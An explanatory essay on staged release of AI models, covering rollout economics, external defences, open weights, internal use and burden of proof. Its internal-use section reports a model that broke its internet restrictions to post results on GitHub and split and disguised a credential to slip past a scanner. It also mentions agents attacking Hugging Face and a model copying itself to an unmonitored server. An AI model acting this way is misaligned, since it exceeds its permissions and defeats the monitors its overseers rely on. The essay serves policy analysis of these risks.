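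The strongest reply uses the same model. If society cannot withdraw the system, learning that it is harmful doesn't stop the damage, and with these numbers a full release is worth zero on average. Releasing to half the users gives the best available result, 0.18. Society is then half as likely to notice harm in time, but if it does notice, it is left with only half the damage.

In the model, Gans also assumes that damage grows in proportion to use. This fits the harms he mainly has in mind, such as lost jobs and misinformation, but not a pandemic that one user could start. OpenAI concedes part of this point, saying it may limit some future models to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies a model has developed.

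### Holding back when harm cannot be undone

Bowman wrote in 2023 that some risks, such as those involving unconventional weapons, might be impossible to mitigate adequately if people discovered them only after release. Even if the developer quickly blocks the model, a user who has already learned from it how to make a weapon will keep that knowledge.

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They find that when society learns about a technology simply as time passes, it is best to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. They also find that companies left to themselves will not do this if they don't bear all the damage to society.

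Waiting to release a model doesn't reveal every kind of surprise. It gives researchers time to improve their tests and others a chance to prepare defences. But if OpenAI had locked GPT-3 away for a year, the delay alone would not have shown that the model could solve problems step by step, because someone had to use it to find out. A rule to wait until a model's abilities are known may therefore never allow a release.

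Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a regulator faces a company that knows at least as much but cares less about the harm or gains more from success. They recommend a cap on how far the company may expand the technology by each date. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in, and the company can always go slower.

The regulator caps expansion of the technology at the pace it would choose itself, given what it knows. A company that is keener to expand will stay below the cap only if it has private information that makes caution worthwhile, and then the public gains too. Whatever the company knows, the public can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator had run the release. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee. If the technology has a finite number of levels,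 this cap is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This matters because a regulator is unlikely to keep to a limit it later wants to change.

This is good support for staged release, but it doesn't determine how large each stage should be. The theorem assumes that the regulator can calculate its best path, which requires an estimate of how likely harm is and how quickly use will reveal it. For an ability that nobody has imagined, any estimate is largely a guess.

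A company may also achieve little by restricting a model if its competitors don't do the same. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. If they are right, restricting a model delays wide access to its abilities by only a few months, and the delay is useful mainly if other people use it to prepare.

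### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into those preparations. In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), they give the example of a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. A model asked to write it has no access to the page behind the link, so it could reliably refuse such requests only by refusing to write emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses work better because they act where the harm happens.

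This argument is especially strong for unknown abilities. A scanner that blocks a harmful link works whether a person or a model wrote the email, and whether or not the developer knew the model could write it. Similarly, a company that checks orders for synthetic DNA can stop a dangerous one without knowing how the customer learned what to order.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point to software that finds flaws in other software. Such tools have been better than people at some of this work for years, anyone can download them, and defenders use them routinely. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that past transitions of this kind were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down large shopping sites.

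The best objection is based on what they themselves concede. They say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, that the US government has done little about it, and that defences outside the model are very costly for the rest of society. A developer deciding on a release this month has to consider hospitals as they are now, and can't rely on defences that nobody has paid for. Some new abilities may also enable attacks that nobody can defend against yet.

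Each approach can be right in some cases. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for material such as AI-generated sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce whatever the user's purpose.

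### Publishing the weights

A developer can end its response to a harmful ability in a closed model by blocking the ability, but its response never ends if the model has open weights. If people used an open-weight model 100 million times a day, the harm rate in the earlier example would give 100 harmful uses a day, or 36,500 a year, for as long as that use continued. *The Open-Weight Problem* points out that these models generally come with no monitoring, so the developer may not see the harmful uses that would have alerted it.

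The best case for publishing a model's weights anyway is that outsiders can find what the developer missed. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* makes this case, though its writer thinks release would also have serious downsides. Outside researchers can train an open model further, study its internal activity and use versions that don't refuse requests. He thinks this work and greater public awareness lower the risk that AI systems will one day escape human control, a risk he puts at roughly 30 per cent.

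Against this, he estimates that publishing models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Nearly all of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a disaster. He puts deaths from COVID-19 at around 30 million, and thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so his total implies an increase closer to 0.3 points. He calls the estimate quite uncertain.

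He still thinks the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, but not by enough for him to campaign for such releases. He expects the balance to change once models can copy themselves and survive without human help, or make AI research perhaps one and a half times as fast.

One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, companies could publish only small models and keep most of the benefit. The writer agreed that the value of large open models was uncertain, and that they would matter much less if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed ones. Such access would also avoid the main drawback of publishing, because a company can end it if someone finds a dangerous ability.

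### Internal use comes before release

A developer's own staff usually get a model before the public does. This stage of a release has the fewest users, and the developer can watch it most closely.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which this worked fairly well. The company had given some staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The public benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour looking for a flaw in the restrictions that kept it off the internet, found one and posted its results on GitHub.

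In another case, a scanner blocked the model because it detected an access credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while the program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so checking actions one at a time was not enough.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. This account comes from OpenAI itself, which published it on 20 July 2026, the day it found that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

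Even in the GitHub case, OpenAI could not fully undo the leak. It quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited the method. The leak was harmless because the method was a faster way to train a small model, but a method of attack would have spread in the same way.

Internal use is also a limited sample. If staff use a model 100,000 times a day, an ability that appears in one use in 10 million will take an average of 100 days to show up. Staff at an AI company also spend much of their time programming, and may never ask for the things that schoolchildren or novelists ask for.

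The larger problem is that internal use can itself cause the harm. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a powerful model with aims of its own might get past a company's security and copy itself to a server that nobody monitors. Limiting the number of users gives little protection, because one use could be enough. For this kind of risk, the developer needs an argument for safety before staff start using the model, and perhaps before training ends.

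### Who should bear the burden of proof

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting a technology before it has done harm requires a stronger justification than usual, especially if less restrictive measures would work. A restriction also affects the company and its harmless users, not just the few people who would misuse the model. No developer could meet a requirement to prove that a model has no dangerous abilities. CFG notes that even the UK's AI Safety Institute said it would not declare any system "safe".

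There are better reasons to put the burden on the developer. It has the model, the training records and the money to run tests, and it profits from the release while other people bear much of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that a developer that looks hard for ways to misuse its model may find one it can't prevent. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous tool, so it has an incentive not to look. This incentive would be stronger if outsiders had to prove the danger, since they usually have less access and less time.

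The developer should therefore bear the burden of proof, but only for claims that it can prove. It can report how hard it searched for hidden abilities and how often its methods find abilities that someone has planted. It can also show how quickly it would notice and respond to a problem at the next stage of the release, and how much harm might occur in the meantime. This burden need not be heavy for a small release of a closed model. It should be much heavier for open weights, because the developer cannot correct a mistake after releasing them.

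The case for restricting a model is weaker if an equally capable one is already public. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. This standard is sensible for known abilities but harder to apply to unknown ones, because two models with the same test scores may still differ in abilities nobody has discovered.
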